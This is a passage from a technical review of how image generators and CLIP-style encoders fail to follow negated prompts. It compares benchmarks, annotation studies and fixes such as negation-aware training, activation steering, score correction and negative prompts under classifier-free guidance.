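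Nine human annotators rated images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 for 300 representative pairs. They saw only the image and a positive phrase such as "lit lamp", so the negation couldn't confuse them. The negated thing was visible in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts.

The automatic ratings give a similar figure, 85.3%, but the close match depends on the cut-off for "visible". Both figures use a cut-off of 0.5, which Gautam and colleagues chose after seeing the results. With the original cut-off of 0.3, people found the thing absent in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the automatic ratings.

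Human annotators and the automatic method chose the same label for only 42% of individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Most of the mismatch arose because the annotators labelled 59.8% of the pairs "still present", including more than half of those that the automatic method had called partly suppressed or too weak to judge. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, and one group of three used the rating scale inconsistently.

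The human result is the stronger evidence, but it covers only two open models, and a language model wrote the prompts. Some of those prompts are odd, like one that asks for "No solitary Acacia tree". Others negate a state, like one that asks for an "uncovered" fish tank, and drawing a covered tank is a subtler mistake than drawing a forbidden object.

By both counts, generators almost never reverse the instruction by drawing the tiger only when the prompt calls it absent. There were five reversals among about 456,000 pairs in the automatic ratings, and people found three in 600. The automatic count is low partly because a reversal requires a rating below 0.3 for the positive image, and only about 0.6% of pairs had one. Without thresholds, the negated image rated more than 0.10 higher than the positive one in 4% to 8% of pairs, though random variation between images could account for some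 of these.

### Proprietary models on simple requests

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, counted failures instead of averaging ratings, and their results for proprietary models look much better. They gave eight systems template prompts with words such as "no", "without" and "never". Claude Opus 5, a multimodal language model, labelled whether each image wrongly showed the excluded thing. GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and Ideogram v3 drew it in at most 12% of images, while the five open models drew it in 34% to 64%.

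GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image are the same models that scored only about 0.09 on T2I-NSI. The two results are compatible, because an NSI of 0.09 isn't a success rate and the automatic method left most of these models' pairs unjudged. The tasks also differ, since Huang and colleagues' templates negate only existence, whereas T2I-NSI also negates states, relations and combinations, which are often harder to draw. Nobody has yet repeated Gautam and colleagues' human study with the proprietary models, so for simple requests the 12% is the more useful figure. Its labels are also better validated, with a kappa of 0.70 against human annotators across all of Huang and colleagues' prompt types.

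This figure describes a whole service, not just an image generator. Huang and colleagues note that the proprietary systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image, while the open models received the exact wording. The negation may therefore never reach the proprietary generators. GPT-Image and Gemini don't reveal their rewritten prompts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gap comes from rewriting and how much from better generators.

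### Negated colours, materials and positions

Someone who asks for "a non-wooden bench" still wants a bench. A picture of an empty park contains no wooden bench, but it doesn't follow the prompt. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests requests of this kind and counts an image as correct only if every named object appears. Benchmarks such as GenAI-Bench and UniGenBench++ include negation as one skill among many, but Elfatairy and colleagues point out that these benchmarks don't pair negated prompts with positive ones.

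NegT2IBench has 4,800 prompts about colour, material, direction, distance, relative size and depth. Each prompt contains up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Long prompts are hard for generators even without negation, so the comparisons hold the number of statements and objects constant and change only how many statements are negated.

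A language model picked combinations that someone could plausibly ask for without the negation. This avoids prompts like "a cup that is not flying", which almost any picture of a cup would satisfy. Software scores each image by locating the named objects, then measuring their colours, materials, sizes, positions and depth. Its results on 600 test images agreed with the majority of three annotators at a kappa of 0.72.

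Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven open configurations, generating four images per prompt. Nine of them did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by 22.7 points on average. The table shows a selection.

| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
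| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Negation lowered accuracy most for colour, from 85.0% on prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% on prompts like "a non-red cup". Accuracy fell by 17.0 points for material, 16.6 for relative size and 14.6 for direction. Longer prompts were much harder. When prompts had two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of its images entirely right.

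The most common error was drawing what the prompt ruled out, which accounted for 41.5% of all failed statements, positive and negated. Another 25.9% were positive statements that the image contradicted, and most of the rest came from missing or surplus objects. Half of the benchmark's statements are negated, so these figures imply that a forbidden colour, material or relation appeared for about 49% of the negated statements. When a prompt contained one statement of each kind, the negated one caused 43% of the failures and the positive one 26%.

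### Passing by accident

A correct image doesn't prove that the generator used the negation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a variant with a different text encoder were the only configurations that did better on negated statements than on positive ones, and they were by far the weakest overall. A generator that places two objects more or less at random will seldom put the backpack above the parking meter on request, but it will often satisfy "not above". Janus-Pro-7B's small drop from positive to negated statements is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It scored lower than FLUX.2-klein-9B on positive statements, so its score had less room to fall, although its 54.8% on negated statements was the highest of any configuration.

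Accidental passes matter most for distance and depth. The scoring software classes every measurable pair of objects as either near or far, so "not far" means "near". When the software could measure both objects, only 48% of the negated distance statements in the benchmark held, about the rate expected by chance. Accuracy on single distance statements was 45.8% for positive ones and 43.2% for negated ones, but this small gap is not good evidence that generators handle negation well. If "near" and "far" have little effect on the images, adding "not" can't lower accuracy much.

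The software sometimes can't determine which object is in front. A positive depth statement then fails, but a negated one passes because the image doesn't show the forbidden relation. This can be correct, since two objects side by side are neither in front of nor behind each other, but it is weak evidence that the generator followed the prompt. Of the correct negated depth statements, 55.5% passed this way. That largely explains why depth was the only category where models did better with a negation (44.0%) than without one (41.7%).

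Adding the prompt "a cup" to "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" would show how often the cup comes out red when no color is specified. This would help distinguish understanding of the negation from chance. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that this control is missing and leave it for future work. NegT2IBench also uses only two phrasings of negation and doesn't test whether a generator can leave out a whole object, which is what most exclusion rules require.

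### Objects that belong to the scene

Some failures come more from what the generator learned to associate with the scene than from how it reads "no". *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bakery with no bread. Most photos of bakeries contain bread, so a generator trained on them learns to draw bread for the word "bakery" alone. The negation then has to cancel the bread implied by "bakery" as well as the bread named in the prompt. A room with no bread is easier to draw because the word "room" doesn't suggest bread.

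Park, Singh and colleagues illustrate this difference with example images but don't measure how failure rates rise with the strength of the association. Still, the explanation fits how these models learn. As with CLIP, few captions in the training data mention what is missing from an image, and photos of bakeries without bread are also rare. The denoising network therefore has few examples of what such a bakery looks like, and even a perfect text encoder couldn't make up for that shortage.

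Better text encoders have helped only a little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP alone, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5. Park, Singh and colleagues tested all three on 480 prompts that exclude an object, and scored the images with TIFA, a metric based on a model's answers to questions about each image. The average score was 0.46 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.66 for FLUX.1. These models differ in much more than their encoders, so the encoders may not account for all of the gain.

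Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both scored only 0.25 on prompts with "without". All three models scored above 0.7 on prompts with "no", but "no" isn't necessarily easier to follow, because the two sets of prompts also describe different scenes. Prompts with "nobody" got some of the highest scores, perhaps because many of those pictures wouldn't have contained people anyway.

In the NegT2IBench experiments, giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder with extra training on negation raised overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Elfatairy and colleagues caution that the two versions also used different guidance settings. But they reasonably point out that an encoder that represents "not red" differently from "red" helps only if the generator can use the difference.

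Huang and colleagues found signs of the same problem inside diffusion models. The image part of the network gave almost as much attention to objects the prompt merely mentioned as to objects it requested. Negating words such as "no" and "without" got less attention than ordinary words. Attention alone doesn't prove what caused the error, since the vector for "lamp" could carry the information that the lamp is absent. But attention weights can't be negative, so a "lamp" vector that still mostly means "lamp" will tend to add a lamp to the picture.

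In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how CLIP's text encoder handles "not". They paired an abstract word with a concrete one, such as "love" and "cat", and compared the embedding of "love not cat" with combinations of the two words' separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 with the sum of the two words and 0.27 with "love" minus "cat", so the encoder treated the phrase much more like a list of two things to draw than like a subtraction.

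Popular evaluation methods may have helped to hide the problem. Most of them reward an image for showing each thing the prompt mentions. Huang and colleagues found that CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt, even favours images with the unwanted object. A developer who uses such a score to choose between two versions of a generator could pick the one that is worse at negation.

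A generator's design may affect how well it handles negation. The two best models on single negated statements in NegT2IBench, Janus-Pro-7B and BLIP3-o NEXT, both generate images at least partly autoregressively, as GPT-4o does. Two models are too few to show that this design explains their scores, especially since some passes are accidental. Both models also failed on about half of these prompts.

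### Whether naming something makes it more likely

People who complain about elephants in their pictures often suspect that the prompt itself put them there. Testing this requires a comparison with silence, in which the prompt describes the same scene and doesn't mention the elephant at all. If p_silent is the chance that something appears without a mention and p_negated is its chance after a "no", then the effect of the exclusion is

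$$\text{suppression}=p_{\text{silent}}-p_{\text{negated}}$$

A negative result means the exclusion backfired. NSI doesn't measure this, because it compares the negated prompt with one that asks for the thing. The following percentages are invented to show the difference.

| Prompt | Bread in a bakery | Pink elephant beside a plate of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for it | 98% | 90% |
| Names it after "no" | 80% | 40% |
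| Doesn't mention it | 85% | 0% |

In this example, compared with prompts that don't mention the object, negation removed bread from some pictures but put elephants in 40% of pictures, none of which would otherwise have had one. Comparing negated prompts only with prompts that request the object is misleading, because the gap is 50 points for the elephant and 18 for the bread, which makes the generator seem much better at leaving out elephants.

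Image generators sometimes draw an object that the prompt says is absent. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a 2024 paper on steering models from within, added the sentence "A pink elephant cannot be seen anywhere" to captions about unrelated scenes, such as a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate, or a cake with coloured stars. The paper shows cases where SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 drew the elephant anyway, even with "a pink elephant" in the negative-prompt field as well. Nothing else in the captions suggests an elephant, so its name in the prompt is the only plausible source. The paper presents these as examples of failure and doesn't report how often they occur.

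Hwang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw an abstract idea without an unrelated object, such as loneliness without a turtle or wisdom without a shoe. The object appeared in 75.54% of cases. They conclude that naming an object can make it much more likely to appear, but they never tested the prompts with the object left out. The object would probably appear much less often in that case, since few pictures of loneliness contain a turtle.

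The prompts Hwang and colleagues used probably exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. In a prompt for "loneliness" without a "turtle," the turtle is the only concrete thing to draw. When they added a dictionary definition of the abstract word, the share of images with the unwanted object fell to about 65%. It fell further, to about 52%, when they replaced "without" and asked for one object "instead of" the other. Both changes give the generator something else to draw, though the second still names the unwanted object.

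*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares FLUX-dev prompts with and without an added exclusion, written as "without" and the name of an unwanted thing. Adding the exclusion lowered the score for suppressing the thing, where higher is better, from 14.38 to 3.88. In some examples, the thing appeared only after the exclusion was added. The comparison isolates the effect of mentioning the thing only where the original prompt didn't already name it, but the exclusion clearly made suppression worse.

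The colour results from NegT2IBench can also be used to estimate roughly how often a forbidden colour would appear by chance. The benchmark's negated colours are spread about evenly over ten options, so if colours had nothing to do with objects, a cup from a prompt that mentions no colour would match the forbidden one about 10% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the language model favoured plausible colours and the scoring software counts two closely matched colours as both present.

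When the prompt contained a negation, 68.7% of the single-statement colour images failed. Some failed because objects were missing or extra, but such errors affected at most 15.0% of the images from positive prompts, since the other 85.0% were entirely correct. If object errors are about as common with negated prompts, at least 53.7% of the images showed the forbidden colour. That is so far above 10% that "non-red" very likely makes a cup red more often than leaving its colour unspecified would.

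Huang and colleagues built a comparison of this kind into their benchmark. They replaced the name of the unwanted object with a blank, generated the images again and counted how often the object still appeared. This accounts for objects that the scene itself suggests, such as a plane at an airport. The blanked prompt isn't quite the same as one that leaves out the negation, because the "no" stays in the sentence with nothing after it.

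The researchers also found that mentioning a thing can lead a generator to draw it wrongly even when the prompt contains no negation. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. All eight systems made mistakes of this general kind in at least 32% of images for each of the three other prompt types: comparisons, things a character only imagines, and things hidden from view. The researchers had picked those prompts because a generator had already failed on them, so the rate for everyday prompts is likely to be lower. They conclude that generators tend to draw anything named in the text they receive.

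Leaving something out of the prompt is therefore safer than negating it when the scene wouldn't normally contain it, at least with open models that receive the user's exact words. Leaving it out helps much less when it normally comes with the scene, like the swords in the blacksmith's workshop.

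## Training models on negation

CLIP's training captions seldom mention what a photo lacks, so an obvious fix is to train it further on captions that do. This negation-aware training uses far fewer images than the original training did. Language models write most of these captions, since people rarely describe what is missing from a photo.

### How to caption an absence

"A kitchen with no giraffe" is true of almost any photo of a kitchen, so it doesn't help to tell one kitchen from another. A caption is more useful when the missing object is one you would expect to see. To produce such captions, Park and colleagues give a language model, Llama-3-8B, the caption of a COCO photo and ask it to name an object that the caption doesn't mention but the photo probably contains. They then show the photo to LLaVA-1.6, a multimodal model, and ask whether the object is there. If the answer is no, Llama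 adds the absence to the caption, so the caption for a living room might gain the words "with no curtains".

The check matters because the language model's output is only a guess. If LLaVA fails to detect a ball in the grass, the new caption will wrongly describe the image as having no ball, and training on that caption will reinforce the error the training was meant to fix.

To test whether the denied objects need to be plausible, Park and colleagues also made captions that deny random objects. After training on these, the smallest CLIP model scored 73.8% on VALSE, the benchmark with pairs such as "there are giraffes" and "there are no giraffes". It scored 80.2% after training on plausible absences. For the three larger versions, the difference was one to four points.

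This method covers missing objects but not actions or properties. For those, Park and colleagues used VQAv2, a collection of questions about images. They picked questions whose answer is "no" and had Llama work the answer into the caption, which produced phrases such as "not swimming" and "not in the wild". Together, the two methods produced 229,000 image-caption pairs.

Alhamoud and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, starting from about 10 million image-caption pairs in CC12M, a collection from the web. They used an object detector instead of a chat model to check that each image contained the objects its caption mentions and lacked the proposed extra objects. A language model then wrote three negated captions per image, about 30 million in all, plus 40 million for a multiple-choice exercise.

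### The shortcut that ConCLIP learned

ConCLIP, an earlier model by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, learned mainly from false captions. Its training set, CC-Neg, contains 188,000 images, each with a true caption and a false version made with a template that denies something the image shows. For example, "a dog on a sofa" might become "a sofa and no dog". Training moves the model's representation of each image closer to that of the true caption and further from that of the false one.

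Since the negated captions are false, an encoder can do well at this by moving every caption with a "no" in it away from the images, without learning what each one negates. ConCLIP seems to have learned something close to that. In Alhamoud and colleagues' plots, it separates negated captions from affirmative ones but gathers the negated captions near a single point, whatever object they negate. Sammani and colleagues found that it gives negated queries lower similarity scores than any other queries and often returns unrelated photos, such as pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge".

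Alhamoud and colleagues blame the failure on the training captions, which follow a single template for combining a present object with an absent one. Park and colleagues instead point out that ConCLIP's developers wrote the negated captions first and then looked for similar images in a fixed pool, so the images may not fit the captions well.

### Making "no" decide the match

True negated captions don't automatically solve the problem, because CLIP's usual loss still lets the encoder find the right photo by the caption's other words. Alhamoud and colleagues therefore added the multiple-choice exercise, in which each image comes with one correct caption and three wrong ones that differ in what they affirm or deny. For a batch of M images, the loss is

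$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,c_i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(s_{i,j})}$$

where s_{i,j} is the score of image i with its caption j, and c_i is the number of the correct caption.

If an image shows a bare desk and the caption options include "a desk with no lamp" and "a desk with a lamp", an encoder that ignores "no" gives both captions the same score. The correct caption's probability then can't exceed one half, so the loss for this image can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. To reduce the loss further, the encoder has to use the "no".

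The full training objective combines this loss with CLIP's usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Total}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}$$

Alhamoud and colleagues also trained CLIP on CC12M's ordinary captions. This control is important because any extra training on good captions might help. The table gives the COCO results in per cent.

| Further training of CLIP | Recall@5, original captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Multiple-choice accuracy |
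|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on negated captions raised recall on negated queries by 9.8 points, but training on ordinary captions raised it by 6.5, so only about a third of the gain comes from the negations. The negated captions also nearly closed the gap between recall on ordinary queries and recall on negated ones. An encoder that learned to ignore phrases like "there's no fork" would close that gap too, so the result doesn't prove that the model understands negation.

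The multiple-choice results are better evidence. Training on ordinary captions lowered accuracy, while training on negated captions raised it by 8.1 points and the combined training raised it by 15.2. But the best of these models still chose a wrong caption almost half the time, and the test questions had the same format as its training exercise.

The combined training also made retrieval worse. Recall on negated queries was 51.9%, lower than after training on ordinary captions. The last row matches the scores Alhamoud and colleagues report for α = 0.99, so a weight of just 1% on the multiple-choice loss raised accuracy by about seven points and lowered ordinary recall by more than four. With α = 0, accuracy reached 59.4%.

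How much retrieval worsens depends on the model and the material. NegCLIP, which had already received extra training on COCO captions, improved from 28.6% to 56.2% on the multiple-choice questions, and its recall on negated queries was still a percentage point higher than after ordinary training. But when Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP on video clips, the combined training lowered recall on negated queries from 45.8% to 43.9%.

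### Training only the text encoder

To make NegationCLIP, Park and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained only the text encoder on their 229,000 pairs. Because the image embeddings don't change, a search service wouldn't have to process its photos again, and engineers can put the new text encoder into other systems that use CLIP.

Besides VALSE, they tested it on their own benchmark, NegRefCOCOg. It contains 440 negated descriptions from a dataset of phrases that single out one of several similar objects in a photo. The encoder sees two sections of the photo, perhaps with a man in each, and has to choose the one that fits "a man not wearing a hat". Guessing would get 50%. These are the results for ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP:

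| Further training of the text encoder | VALSE | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.85% | 57.27% |
| Original captions of the same images | 74.91% | 60.00% |
| Negated captions | 79.59% | 62.95% |

Again, much of the improvement came from additional training of any kind. On VALSE, training on the original captions accounts for 8.1 of the 12.7 points gained. On NegRefCOCOg, training on the negated captions produced 25 more correct answers than no additional training, but only 13 more than training on the original captions.

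The split is very different for the smallest CLIP. Training on the original captions lowered its VALSE score from 71.0% to 68.4%, while training on the negated ones raised it to 80.2%. Negated captions beat the original ones on both benchmarks for all four versions of CLIP, so negation seems to help, although it is hard to say how much.

NegationCLIP appears to have kept most of its general ability. The ViT-L/14 version's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Its recall on COCO rose from 60.0% to 72.8%, but the training images also came from COCO, so some of that gain probably comes from familiarity with its caption style. The same training raised the VALSE scores of three SigLIP models by 6 to 9 points. The improvement on CelebA's face photos was smaller, from 60.8% to 64.0%.

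### Flaws in the tests

A model can pass some negation benchmarks without using the images. In CC-Neg and the negation part of CREPE, every caption with a negation is false, so a program could get every answer right by choosing the caption without a "no". Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model given no images outperformed vision-language models on these tests.

ConCLIP scored 99.7% on CC-Neg. On NegRefCOCOg, where every description contains a negation and the shortcut doesn't help, ConCLIP's smallest version scored 55.5%, slightly below the original CLIP. VALSE doesn't have CC-Neg's bias, but it tests only the word "no" and only whether objects are present.

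As described earlier, retrieval scores don't separate errors about the exclusion from ordinary retrieval errors. Sammani and colleagues instead have a multimodal model judge first whether a photo fits the description and, if it does, whether the excluded object is there. The photo passes only if it fits and the object is missing.

They applied this test to each encoder's top-ranked photo for the NegBench captions. The table shows the results with their largest judge. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

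| Encoder | Photo fits the description | Photo also lacks the excluded object | Share of fitting photos that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP trained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

NegCLIP's large lead comes almost entirely from matching the description. When the photo it picks fits the description, the excluded object is absent about as often as with the original CLIP. All four shares are high, partly because many photos that fit a long description wouldn't contain the excluded object anyway.

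The models differ more clearly on Sammani and colleagues' 900 short queries. The original CLIP's top photo was correct for 44.9% of them, compared with 53.1% for Alhamoud and colleagues' model, 46.0% for NegCLIP and 30.7% for ConCLIP. So training on varied, accurate negations seems to help, though even the best model's top photo was wrong for nearly half of the queries.

### Steering along a negation direction

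Sammani and colleagues also tried to improve CLIP without changing its weights. They used the classifiers that they had trained to detect negation in the text encoder's internal vectors. A linear classifier of this kind is itself a list of numbers that defines a direction in the vector space, pointing from ordinary captions towards negated ones. When a query contains a negation, they push the encoder's vector along that direction:

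$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

Here h is the vector at the end of the text, and w is the negation direction scaled to length 1. The factor ‖h‖ makes the push proportional to the length of h. The method adds this push at every layer, and α = 0.13 worked best, so each new vector is 87% of the old one plus a push 13% as long as the old one. If α is too large, the vector loses too much of what the caption describes.

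With steering, the top photo passed for 54.3% of the short queries under the largest judge, slightly more than with Alhamoud and colleagues' model. That model led by one or two points under the two smaller judges, so the methods are roughly tied. At least one of the top five photos passed for 98.0% of the queries with steering, against 88.0% with the trained model, and steering also led under both smaller judges. However, Sammani and colleagues seem to have picked the value of α by its results on these same queries, which would give steering an advantage.

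The method needs only 4,000 captions with their negated versions and no images. It isn't clear why it works. The direction is the same for every query, so it can't specify which object should be missing. Adding it in the early layers may change what the later layers take from the other words, but the experiments don't test this.

Sammani and colleagues also tested unusual requests, such as "a book not made of paper" and "a giraffe but not outdoors". Steering put a correct image first for 80% of the queries, compared with 60% for the original CLIP and 50% each for NegCLIP and the model from Alhamoud and colleagues. Sammani's team takes this as a sign that training on synthetic captions makes an encoder less adaptable. But the test has only ten queries, so each trained model succeeded on just one fewer than CLIP.

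### Combining true and false negations

ConCLIP was trained on false negations, captions that negate something in the image, and NegationCLIP on true ones, which negate something absent. Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, trained CLIP on both. The training moves an image's embedding away from false negations and towards true ones. Another part of the loss separates the true negated caption from the original caption, so that the encoder doesn't treat them as the same.

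Training on both true and false negations makes ConCLIP's shortcut much less useful, because an encoder that rejected every caption containing "no" would fail on the true ones. When Xu removed the part of the loss that pulls images towards true negations, the smallest model's accuracy on NegRefCOCOg fell from 64.6% to 54.8%, below the original CLIP's 57.7%. This supports the idea that training only against false negations can do harm.

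Xu updated only the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers, after finding that the early layers learn negation more easily. This fits Quantmeyer and colleagues' finding that information about "no" starts to spread to other words around layer 4. Training all 12 layers gave slightly lower scores on both benchmarks.

The overall gains are modest. Xu reports improvements of up to 12.5% on NegRefCOCOg, but these are relative to the original score, and the largest absolute gain is 7.3 percentage points. With the smallest CLIP model, Omni-NegCLIP beats NegationCLIP on NegRefCOCOg by 0.7 points, or three of the 440 items. Omni-NegCLIP also scores 99.6% on CC-Neg, but Xu trained it on another part of that dataset, and none of the test's negated captions are true.

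### Subtracting the unwanted object

Xiao and colleagues left CLIP's weights unchanged and corrected its scores. Their add-on, CLIPGlasses, has two parts. One part, called Lens, estimates the embedding of whatever the caption excludes, so for "no dog" it should produce something close to CLIP's embedding of "This image shows a dog". The other, Frame, looks at the caption and the image and predicts how strongly to count the exclusion, as a number λ between 0 and 1. The final score is

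$$S=S_{\text{base}}-\lambda\,\max(S_{\text{neg}},0)$$

where S_base is CLIP's usual score for the caption and S_neg is the image's score with the excluded object. A small classifier switches the subtraction off when the caption contains no negation.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this could fix a ranking. The biased caption "no dog" scored 0.80 with the photo of a dog, 0.99 with the photo of a dog and a cat, and 0.60 with the photo of a cat. The same photos' similarities with "a dog" were 1.00, 0.71 and 0. With λ at 0.9, the corrected scores are −0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, so the photo of the cat alone ranks first. A λ of 0.5 would still rank the photo of both animals first, so a good estimate of λ matters. When Xiao and colleagues removed this part of the system, accuracy on CC-Neg fell from 96.6% to 63.7%.

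Xiao and colleagues trained both CLIPGlasses and ConCLIP on CC-Neg. On NegBench's COCO questions, CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% and ConCLIP scored 25.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the 54.4% that Alhamoud and colleagues report for their own model, because Xiao and colleagues give NegCLIP 10.2%, which matches the lower scores in NegBench's appendix rather than the 28.6% in its main results. On either set of scores, 34.5% is not far above chance.

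The correction largely preserves CLIP's other abilities. ImageNet accuracy was 53.9% for the original CLIP, 53.3% with CLIPGlasses and 51.0% for ConCLIP. But CLIPGlasses changes the score for a finished image and leaves the caption's embedding unchanged, so it could help a search engine or a filter but can't simply replace the text encoder in an image generator.

### Whether a better encoder gives better pictures

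NegationCLIP can replace that encoder. Park and colleagues put it into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, a larger version, without training the generators further. It wasn't obvious that this would work, because they had trained the encoder through the single vector that represents a whole caption, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of the individual tokens.

Their test has 107 prompts written by ChatGPT, such as "a man not wearing a hat" and "a dog not running", with five images for each. A model called mPLUG answers two questions about every image, for example "Is this a man?" and "Is the man wearing a hat?" The image passes if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

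| Generator and text encoder | Images that pass | General prompt-following score (TIFA) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 29.5% | 0.786 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConCLIP | 24.3% | 0.783 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NegationCLIP | 44.9% | 0.790 |
| SDXL, original | 30.8% | 0.849 |
| SDXL, NegationCLIP | 42.1% | 0.802 |

The new encoder helped both generators, although more than half of the images still failed. It also made SDXL worse at following prompts in general, perhaps because Park and colleagues replaced both of its text encoders. Prompts such as "a city without buildings" and "a museum without exhibits" remained difficult. As with the bakery without bread, the scene suggests the excluded thing.

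The exact percentages depend on mPLUG, which is a weak judge. When Elfatairy and colleagues compared automatic judges with people, mPLUG's agreement with people was low (a kappa of 0.16), and it accepted only 17.5% of the images that people had accepted. Their prompts were different and often longer, so mPLUG may have done better on Park and colleagues' simple prompts. Mistakes that affect both encoders equally would tend to hide a difference between them, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

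Park and colleagues report an even larger gain on a small set of prompts that ask for a realistic photo of a scene without a certain object. Stable Diffusion left the object out 20% of the time with its original encoder and 94% with NegationCLIP. These prompts don't ask for anything else in particular, so they are easy to satisfy once naming the object no longer makes the generator draw it.

TNG-CLIP (2025), by Cai, Thomason and Rostami, also trains CLIP on negated captions and includes a larger test. According to Elfatairy and colleagues, the test has 2,000 prompts, each with one wanted and one unwanted object, and GPT-4o scores the resulting images. Checking for the wanted object improves on the "scene without" prompts, since a blank or unrelated picture would fail. But neither this test nor Park and colleagues' compares each negated prompt with a positive version, so it is hard to tell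 whether a model fails because of the negation or because of the scene.

NegT2IBench makes that comparison. With NegationCLIP as its encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, and Elfatairy and colleagues estimate that such scores vary by about 0.7 points by chance. On prompts with one negated statement, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 44.3%. The runs also used different guidance scales, 9.0 and 7.5, which control how strongly the prompt steers the image. This difference could have hidden a small benefit or created an apparent one.

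The two results don't necessarily conflict. Many of Park and colleagues' prompts specify that an object is absent, as do most of NegationCLIP's training captions. NegT2IBench never negates whole objects, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails most of its prompts even without a "not". For a rule like "no weapons", Park and colleagues' test is more relevant, but it is much smaller and its judge is less reliable.

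Other systems that use CLIP show a similar pattern. Park and colleagues replaced the text encoder in CLIPSeg, which marks the part of an image that a phrase describes. For negated phrases, the average overlap with the correct area rose only from 0.267 to 0.288, where 1 is perfect, and with ConCLIP it fell to 0.123.

Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that better results will probably require training the generator itself on examples of negation. Captions like those of Park and colleagues could supply part of the material, because they pair real photos with true statements about what is missing. The generator would also need photos of scenes that lack something they normally contain, and such photos are rare.

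Synthetic images could fill that gap. For NegBench's synthetic test set, Alhamoud and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate each scene twice, once with a certain object and once with that object in the negative prompt. They then used a detector to check that the object appeared only in the first image. Such pairs could teach a generator what "without" should change, if the negative prompt removes the object without changing the rest of the scene.

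## Negative prompts and other ways to remove content during generation

When a user enters a negative prompt, the sampler implements the negation as a subtraction at every denoising step, usually through classifier-free guidance.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in 2022 to make images follow their prompts more closely. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's contribution, and the sampler exaggerates it:

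$$\hat{e}=e(\text{empty})+w\,\bigl(e(\text{pos})-e(\text{empty})\bigr)$$

Here e(pos) is the estimate with the user's prompt, called the positive prompt in this setting, and w is the guidance scale. If w is 1, the result is e(pos). A larger w pushes the result further in the same direction.

According to Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, users later discovered that they could put a description of something unwanted in place of the empty prompt:

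$$\hat{e}=e(\text{neg})+w\,\bigl(e(\text{pos})-e(\text{neg})\bigr)$$

Each estimate is a long list of numbers. Suppose that one of them is 0.4 with the positive prompt "a scientist", 0.3 with the empty prompt and 0.9 with the negative prompt "glasses", and that w is 7.5. These values are invented. The two formulas give

$$0.3+7.5\,(0.4-0.3)=1.05$$

$$0.9+7.5\,(0.4-0.9)=-2.85$$

With the empty prompt, the number rises from 0.4 to 1.05, away from 0.3. With "glasses", it falls from 0.4 to −2.85, away from 0.9. The second push is five times as strong because the gap between the estimates is 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the positive and negative estimates were equal, the negative prompt would change nothing at that point.

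Rearranging the formula shows where the negation comes from:

$$\hat{e}=w\,e(\text{pos})-(w-1)\,e(\text{neg})$$

The minus sign in front of e(neg) does the work of "no", so the field should contain "glasses" and not "no glasses".

### Getting from a sentence to a negative prompt

Before a negative prompt can be used, someone has to extract the unwanted content from the request. For "a scientist who is not wearing glasses", the positive prompt becomes "a scientist" and the negative prompt becomes "glasses". If the positive prompt keeps the phrase "not wearing glasses", affirmation bias can make it steer the image towards glasses while the negative prompt steers it away from them.

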